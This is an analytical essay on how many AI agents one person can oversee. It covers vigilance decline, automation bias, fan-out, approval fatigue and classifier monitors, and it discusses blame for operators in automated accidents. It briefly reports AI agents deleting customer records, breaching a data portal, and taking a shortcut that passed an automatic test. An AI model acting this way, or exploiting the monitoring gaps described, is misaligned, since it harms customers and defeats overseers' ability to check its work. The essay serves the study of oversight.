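During the Second World War, British radar operators searching the sea for submarines seemed to miss more of them as a watch went on. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, imitated the job in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. Each volunteer sat alone for two hours watching a plain dial whose pointer moved one small step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. The jumps were easy enough to see, but people found it hard to stay alert for them. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and roughly a quarter or more in each half hour after that.

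Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper about industrial plants. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and that operators lose the skills they need to take over because the system normally does the work. She also noted that if a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

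*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites research in which people who relied on AI became less skilled and less vigilant, and in which programmers felt distant from the code they had to review. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and some is about people using AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, so it is only indirect evidence about full-time overseers.

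One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people cannot get better at it.

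Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the work of supervising a machine into five tasks: planning what the machine should do, teaching it, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the experience. The overseer at the subscription company plans when she decides which agents may delete records, and teaches when she writes their instructions. She can do both at her own pace before the agents start, and can learn from the logs the next day. She has to keep up with the agents only when monitoring and intervening, so those two tasks limit how many she can supervise.

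### When the overseer trusts the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both forms in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid gave no alert for an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without the aid. Students also often followed the aid's advice when the instruments contradicted it.

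AI agents can influence experienced professionals too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time on a choice between two options.

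The analysts were not necessarily making mistakes, since the study's questions can have more than one reasonable answer. But in this trial the agent's preference, which the researchers had picked at random, largely determined the decision, even though companies often say that the agent does the work and the expert makes the decisions. An overseer who signs off on such choices may sincerely think she made them.

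### The fan-out formula

In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, worked with colleagues on a way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. The estimate depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the operator ignores it, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

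Suppose an AI agent can safely work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the overseer's time. She deals with the first agent and leaves it. She now has 12 minutes before it needs her again, which is enough for four other agents at 3 minutes each, so she can supervise five in all. In general, she can serve NT/IT other agents while the first works alone, and adding the first one back gives the formula:

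fan-out = NT/IT + 1

By this estimate, the overseer of ten agents has twice as many as she can handle. Checking all ten takes her 30 minutes, so each agent works alone for 27 minutes at a time, but it can safely be left alone for only 12. To keep up, she would have to cut each check to 80 seconds or use agents that can safely work alone for 27 minutes.

A robot that needs help often stops, so when its operator is too busy to respond, the main loss is time. An AI agent may carry on without help, as the one that deleted the customers' records did, and do damage before its supervisor responds.

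Both times vary widely between tasks, and companies rarely measure them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who usually runs three or four coding agents at once and checks on them when he needs to. That is close to the five in the example and to Medicare's limit of four anaesthesia cases, but one engineer's habit is not enough to confirm the formula.

### What fan-out leaves out

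Switching agents takes time because the overseer has to remember what the next one was doing. If this takes a minute, interaction time rises from 3 minutes to 4 and fan-out falls from five to four.

The formula also assumes that no two agents need the overseer at the same time. If 12 and 3 minutes are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly in the way engineers usually assume when they model queues, an overseer with five agents would have nothing to do for about a fifth of her time. Yet an agent that needed her would wait nearly four minutes on average, because several would often need her at once. A manager who saw her idle might conclude that she could take on more agents, but adding them would make the waits longer.

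Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the formula in 2008 and tested it on a simulation of one operator with several drones. They counted the time drones spent in a queue, the time the operator needed to reorient herself, and the time lost before she noticed that a drone needed attention. Together these delays reduced the number of drones one operator was predicted to be able to supervise by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest cause. The prediction still fell by 36% when the drones were automated enough that the operator only had to handle exceptions.

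Operators can manage more machines if each one rarely needs their attention, so no single number applies to every kind of machine. In an experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirected simulated missiles that otherwise flew themselves. They did worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

These estimates treat the machines as independent, but AI agents often pass work to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents failed to coordinate. Agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, and less well when they must deal with one another as long-lived equals. Quirks that are harmless in one agent might also add up to serious failures in a group. An overseer who checks her agents one at a time may miss these problems. At the subscription company,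 for example, the refund agent's message looked like hundreds of correct ones, and deleting a closed account's records was probably routine.

Fan-out also measures only whether the overseer has time to attend to each agent, not how many mistakes she finds when she does.

### How many errors an overseer catches

How often the agents act and how often they make errors also matter. In an illustration with invented numbers, ten agents each take 40 consequential actions an hour, such as issuing a refund or deleting a record. If 1% of those 400 actions are wrong, the agents make four errors an hour.

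The overseer cannot read everything, so she reads a random 20% of the actions, or 80 an hour. On average these contain 0.8 errors. If she recognises 80% of the errors she reads, she catches 0.64 an hour. If an automatic filter flags 70% of all errors and she reads every flagged action, she reads 2.8 errors an hour and catches 2.24.

| What the overseer reads | Errors in what she reads, per hour | Errors she catches, per hour | Errors that get through, per hour |
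|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of actions | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Everything the filter flags | 2.8 | 2.24 | 1.76 |

Reading more carefully would help her very little in the first case. Even if she recognised every error she read, she would catch only 0.8 of the four errors on average. A rule that penalised her for every missed error would mainly punish her for actions she never had time to read.

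The filter helps a lot if it doesn't raise too many false alarms. If it also flags 5% of the correct actions, she has about 23 flags to read each hour, and roughly one in eight is a real error. She then catches three and a half times as many errors as with random sampling, while reading less than a third as many actions. If it flags 20% of the correct actions, she has about 82 flags to read, slightly more than with random sampling. Most are false alarms, and she may well start to dismiss flags without looking at them.

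She also never sees the 1.2 errors an hour that the filter misses. If she also read a random fifth of the unflagged actions, she would have about 75 more actions to read an hour and would catch only about 0.19 of these errors an hour. But she might learn what kinds of mistake the filter misses.

The 80% figure is the most doubtful number in the example, because an overseer who reads hundreds of actions may recognise far fewer of the errors in them.

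### Approving one command after another

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The figure was 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

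Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, an AI system that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

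The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, none of this easily explains such a large gap.

Testers also got worse with repetition, as Mackworth's volunteers did. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An overseer who had to approve all 400 actions in the example would reach her fiftieth request in under eight minutes.

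Companies often keep a person as a backup in case the automatic check fails. In this experiment, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Requiring human approval for every action would therefore have made the system hardly any safer, but it would have given the company a person to blame.

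People seem to pay more attention when there is less to approve and each decision matters more. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users were reading the plans, but it does not show how many bad plans they caught, because some will have rejected a plan after changing their minds or because they preferred another approach.

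Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and interrupt the agent instead, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from a study of millions of interactions. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

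This could mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that people could also simply have been changing a default setting they disliked. Nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to interrupt. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so the figures mostly describe someone working alongside an agent and are of little use for judging how well one person can oversee ten agents that run all night.

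### Checking agents' work in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who tested how well agents did ordinary laboratory work (*The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, July 2026). The team gave agents set tasks and examined the results afterwards, rather than supervising many agents at once. They had expert knowledge and far more time than most overseers have, but still found some mistakes hard to see.

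In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result fell within the range the automatic test accepted. The team discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent got its answer.

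Numbering was another possible source of error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame of a video. The program still runs, and the graph looks plausible. Ryo, the lead researcher, relied on simple visual checks to catch mistakes in the analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on his graph did not, something had gone wrong earlier. The check took him a few seconds, but he had to know how flies walk. It might not have revealed a shift of one frame.

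Reading everything that agents write is seldom practical. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents had to work out which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer this question. Reading them would take about half an hour at an ordinary pace. If every check took that long and the agents could work alone for only 12 minutes, the supervisor could not fully supervise even two.

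Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if she understands what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. They warn that overseers without these conditions become "moral crumple zones" and take the blame for systems they barely controlled. The fly example shows that a correct-looking answer can pass an automatic test for the wrong reason. But the evidence comes from a few cases in one field, so it cannot show how often agents make such mistakes.

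### One researcher and dozens of agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check from beginning to end. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the only mathematical guidance from people was an occasional broad instruction from Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

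By the fan-out formula, dozens of agents would be far too many for one person. Peng could supervise that many because he did not have to check their mathematics. The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The finished work was 13 million lines long, which would take a person five months to read nonstop at one line per second. Because Lean would reject any false step, Peng could, for most purposes, leave an agent alone for as long as he liked.

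But Lean could not keep the agents organised. In the early attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Peng's team solved this by moving them to a platform that kept a shared map of which statements still needed proof. The project needed a better way to organise the work, which closer supervision by Peng would probably not have provided.

Two months later the company removed the researcher's guidance as well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without anyone steering them. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and recorded finished work in a shared database. People still chose the goal, listed 60 statements for the agents to prove, and supplied 47 results from the earlier project.

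Lean checked whether the proof was right but could not check whether the agents were behaving safely. Martin explains that each agent worked in an isolated environment with no internet access, a classifier examined every command and file change before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. An agent that has a customer database and can send refunds cannot be isolated in the same way.

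Even a proof checker needs some supervision. It can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the agents proved the statement people wanted, so Anthropic used another program to check that the theorem matched the standard version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) also showed that a bug in Lean, since fixed by its developers, allowed a bogus proof of the same theorem to pass. Somebody has to test the checker too, because a fault in it can let the same error through wherever it occurs, while a tired reader may miss just one.

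### Which tasks automatic checks help with

Automatic checks let one person supervise more agents, and they help most when they can test exactly what people care about. For example, all a mathematician needs from Lean is a valid proof of the right theorem. Software tests are less complete, because a program can pass all its tests and still do something nobody wanted. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

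A simple rule can be enough for some office work. If the subscription company's system had refused to delete an account unless the customer had asked to close it, the accident at two in the morning would not have happened, even with nobody awake. The overseer could add as many agents as she liked without making that accident more likely. But nobody could write such a rule for deciding whether an angry customer deserved a refund outside the normal policy, and somebody would still have to read a sample of those decisions.

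Filters can help with tasks where a person has to make the final judgement. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible fraud. The agent put the most suspicious emails first and explained its verdicts. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as those who did not, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, but he assigned analysts at random, which gives stronger evidence than comparing teams that chose to use the agent with teams that did not.

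Some programmers go further and put another agent in charge. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes manager agents that assign work, check it, and bring the human only the decisions that a person must make. Osmani thinks people with this arrangement may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents. They are interrupted less, but the manager agent decides what they see. If it overlooks the same kinds of mistake as the agents it manages, which seems likely when they all use the same AI model, the human may never learn of those mistakes.

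Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to read them properly, but much less so if they are added to a queue of hundreds of other requests.

A company can test how many agents its overseer can manage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see how many the overseer catches. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge the employee. The results could also show that the employer assigned her too many agents, for example if she catches most of the planted errors with four agents but few with ten.

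## Who gets blamed when a supervised machine fails

The first reports of an accident usually name whoever was at the controls. Investigators may take months to establish how much that person could see or could have done, and by then many people have decided who was to blame.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash so that the people inside do not take the full force. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for an accident they had limited power to prevent, and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish thinks this can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

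### A nuclear plant and an airliner

Her first main case is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open, and water that should have cooled the core drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position.

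The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Amid many alarms, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but objects that "human error" nearly always meant the operators' errors. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and they had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

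The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had a better chance of preventing the crash. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without a speed reading, so control passed to the pilots, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. The pilots had enough height and time to recover by pushing the nose down.

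The aircraft's design made this harder. One pilot pushed his stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

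French investigators found a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also quotes an American regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. The regulation has not changed for decades, although autopilots have taken over most of the flying in that time. Pennsylvania's courts took a similar approach to surgeons, whose formal authority stayed fixed while other people took over more of the work.

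### What these cases can show

Elish picked accidents that illustrate her idea, so they show that blame can fall on operators but not how often it does. She also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. A software fault made the machine report that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The New York Times blamed a "computer mistake" in its headline. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because they had no way of knowing about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

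She says she studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. Her argument that people blamed the operators too much also depends on a judgement of how much blame they deserved. Headlines cannot supply that judgement, and the answer differs between her two main cases. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on false information, whereas the Air France pilots, by her own account, had enough information to recover, even if the cockpit made it hard to use.

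### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the driving system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

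The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

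With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had set it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. After that second it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision completely, and by then it couldn't. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

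Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not used it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

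Five months before the crash, the car would have had two people in it, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the driver in the autumn of 2017, after a tablet made note-taking simpler, and told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that the staff who trained the drivers were uneasy about it. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put the second person back.

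Uber had a camera pointed at each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and there is no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber retrained nine and fired nine. The true number of violators was probably higher, since supervisors usually checked only after somebody had reported a possible violation. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

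### One prosecution

Blame did not fall mainly on Vasquez at first. Experts criticised Arizona for letting companies test cars with almost no rules, and Tempe's police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving. She added that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez. About three months later, the police released the streaming records and an analysis that concluded an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. According to Wired, the press then shifted its attention from Uber to Vasquez, and some coverage dwelt on an old criminal conviction unrelated to the crash. The case fits Elish's account less well than Three Mile Island does, because the blame shifted when evidence appeared that the operator had broken a clear and important rule.

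Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the decision about the company to another county. In March 2019 that county's prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. In KPBS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, warned against treating the letter as an exoneration. Prosecutors could still have charged individual managers but never did.

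In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports the arguments at the hearing. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, although Uber had also assigned her the note-taking.

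Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with her parents and son. Respondeat superior would normally require a company to pay for its employee's mistake in this way. But the criminal punishment fell entirely on the employee, and the civil settlements could not shift any of it to Uber.

The NTSB's wording may have encouraged people to see Vasquez as the main culprit. It named her failure to watch the road as the "probable cause", and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and neglect of drivers' tendency to stop paying attention as contributing factors. News reports of the plea said the NTSB had found her to be the main cause. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the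 NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, and TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes him describing the failures of both the driver and the driving system as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

### Experiments on blame

In real accidents the human and the machine make different mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether people are biased against the human. An experiment can keep the mistakes the same and change only who makes them. Awad, Levine and colleagues did this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked Americans to read about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver drove, and the second monitored the first and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each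 driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how far each had caused the death, on a scale up to 100.

In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was the human or the machine. In other stories, as in Tempe, the main driver was on course to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Here participants blamed the human more, whether the human was the main driver or the second driver.

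Much of this difference came from people judging the machine less harshly. In the first study, a machine that was driving scored 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it did the same thing in both cases.

| Study | Participants | How they learned of the crash | Extra blame for a human when both drivers erred (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
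| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Short description, with a choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Imitation newspaper article | 2.6 |

Participants in all five studies blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the gap varied. In the fifth study, which is the best guide to the general public, the machine scored about 66 and the human only two or three points more. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, which would then have little reason to improve their designs. A gap this small is a weak basis for that prediction. A real jury would also hear days of evidence and argument about what each party could have done.

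The results also do not show that people blame humans too much, because no one knows the correct score for either driver. Participants may have thought that a carmaker is less to blame if it reasonably relied on a human to catch mistakes. That view is defensible when the human is alert and has time to act. It is much less defensible when the carmaker knows that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, but the stories did not include that detail.

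The experiments also differ from an office with AI agents. Each human shared one car with one machine, so participants never judged a supervisor who had too many machines to watch. They rated the user and either the car or the company that made it, but not a separate employer that had organised the work. When one person oversees ten agents, that employer may deserve the most blame. Awad and colleagues collected the data for their first three studies in 2016 and 2017, when few people had worked with AI, and they leave open whether the pattern will last as machines become more familiar. They suspect that it extends to fields such as medicine and finance, but did not test this.

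### When an AI agent does the damage

In accidents with AI agents, there has not always been a clear, separate overseer to blame. At PocketOS, the founder himself had given the coding agent its task, so he had to explain and repair the loss.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No employee is publicly known to have been disciplined or sued over this breach or the database deletion at PocketOS. This is weak evidence that overseers of AI agents escape blame, because employers seldom announce disciplining someone. Uber's firing of nine drivers for using their phones became public largely because somebody died and federal investigators asked for the records.

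### Telling a scapegoat from a careless overseer

Operators are sometimes negligent, and the idea of a moral crumple zone can become an excuse for people who ignored their jobs. Some of the strongest criticism of Vasquez came from other Uber drivers. One of them, Flavio Beltran, had lost his job for taking a photograph with his phone. When Wired asked whether her lapse was so different from his, he said hers was "going above and beyond not doing your job".

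One way to judge whether an operator deserves blame is to imagine a careful person with the same information, workload and controls. If the accident would probably have happened anyway, blaming the operator is a mistake. A careful operator at Three Mile Island would have seen the same misleading readings and might well have shut off the same pumps, whereas a careful driver in Tempe would probably have seen Herzberg in time. Flight 447 is harder to classify. The pilots had time to recover, but all three, including the senior pilot who joined the others in the cockpit, failed to work out what was happening.

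The supervisor has to be compared with a realistic careful person, who gets bored and tired. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when it appeared among routine ones, so a supervisor who does the same has probably behaved like most people in her position. That does not prove she took reasonable care, because a whole profession can be careless, as courts told surgeons who relied on the sponge count. But it means that replacing her would achieve little and that her employer should have expected the mistake.

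This defence is hard to make for everything Vasquez did. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails, but it also described her 26-second glance at her phone as deliberate. Both descriptions can be true. Anyone might lose focus after 70 uneventful trips around the same loop, but playing a television show while being paid to monitor the car is a choice, and Uber's rules plainly forbade it.

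However, a careless operator can also be a scapegoat if she is blamed for other people's carelessness as well as her own. Uber removed the second person, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and hardly ever checked whether its drivers were watching the road. Any of these decisions could have led to a death even with a more conscientious driver, who would still have looked away sometimes. Vasquez's conviction for endangerment seems fair to me for what she did, but the decision not to charge anyone else is much harder to defend, especially as the prosecutor gave no reasons. There may have been good ones, since it is often difficult to prove that a company committed a crime.

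The same comparison works for the supervisor of ten agents. She would be careless if she had ignored an alert that reached her or approved a mass deletion without reading it. But the company would be making her a scapegoat if it blamed her for the deletion at two in the morning, which even a careful overseer would probably have missed.

Telling which of these happened requires evidence about both the supervisor and the company. In Tempe, a camera had filmed Vasquez's face throughout the trip, and the video became central to the case against her. But investigators had to use interviews and company documents to reconstruct the decision to take the second person out of the car. Software that manages AI agents can likewise log every approval a supervisor gives and how many seconds she took. Unless the company also records who assigned her ten agents and any warning she gave that ten was too many,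 the evidence after an accident will mostly be about her.

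## Whether sole responsibility without full control is coherent and fair

Suppose investigators had a complete log of the night the ten agents deleted the customers' records, and found that the overseer had taken every reasonable precaution. Most people would agree that she does not deserve blame. It is harder to say whether anyone else does, or whether she is still responsible in some other way.

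The argument that she is not to blame goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for something only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what was happening.
2. Someone who oversees many AI agents lacks that control and knowledge for most of what they do.
3. So she does not deserve blame for most of what they do.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The figures on fan-out and missed errors support the claim about control and knowledge for an overseer with ten busy agents, but not for one with two slow agents that cannot delete anything. The words "should have known" keep the argument from excusing an overseer who could easily have found out what her agents were doing, such as one who never opens the activity log.

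The argument is only about blame, and leaves open what the overseer's duties were, whether she owes an explanation and who pays.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*, starting with ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions, even unwritten ones, give the user control because he can learn from them what the product will do.

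A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground it can cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it correctly, but the vehicle's decision depended on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

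In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he considers having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. But the program is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine came with an expert, nobody would need the machine. Companies put ten agents under one overseer for a similar reason, since paying people to check every action would use up much of the money they hoped to save.

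Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in 2007, and *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) sets it out in detail. Suppose a robot that makes its own decisions attacks soldiers who are clearly surrendering. Neither its programmers nor the commander who sent it made that decision, and punishing the robot is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible for "machines whose decisions they did not control". He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

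Champagne and Tonkens stress that his argument concerns robots able to reject their instructions and choose their own ends, and that no military robot at the time could do this. Similarly, an agent that issues refunds pursues a goal and uses tools that somebody gave it, and the company could have given it fewer tools.

Even if the overseer is blameless, there may be no responsibility gap, because somebody else may be to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea of a gap to AI agents and notes that users, developers and deployers each lack complete control, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. That is true, but people seldom need complete control to be at fault. For example, a manager who gave an overseer three more agents, knowing that she could not keep up, had enough control to be at fault.

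Sometimes nobody will be at fault. Matthias accepts this for older machines, such as a remotely driven Mars vehicle that a technician on Earth loses because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the loss through taxes or insurance. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls writers who think existing institutions can cope with such cases "deflationists", and those who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists". The deflationists seem right about blame, so long as somebody compensates the victims. In the English case of the cracked anaesthetic containers, nobody was at fault and the two paralysed men received nothing. Finding someone at fault would have helped them mainly because the law made their compensation depend on it.

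### Blame for starting the agents

One reply to the argument is that the overseer had no control at two in the morning but is still responsible, because she went home at six in the evening and left the agents running. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "tracing". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains it with the example of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car by the time he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew that he would drive.

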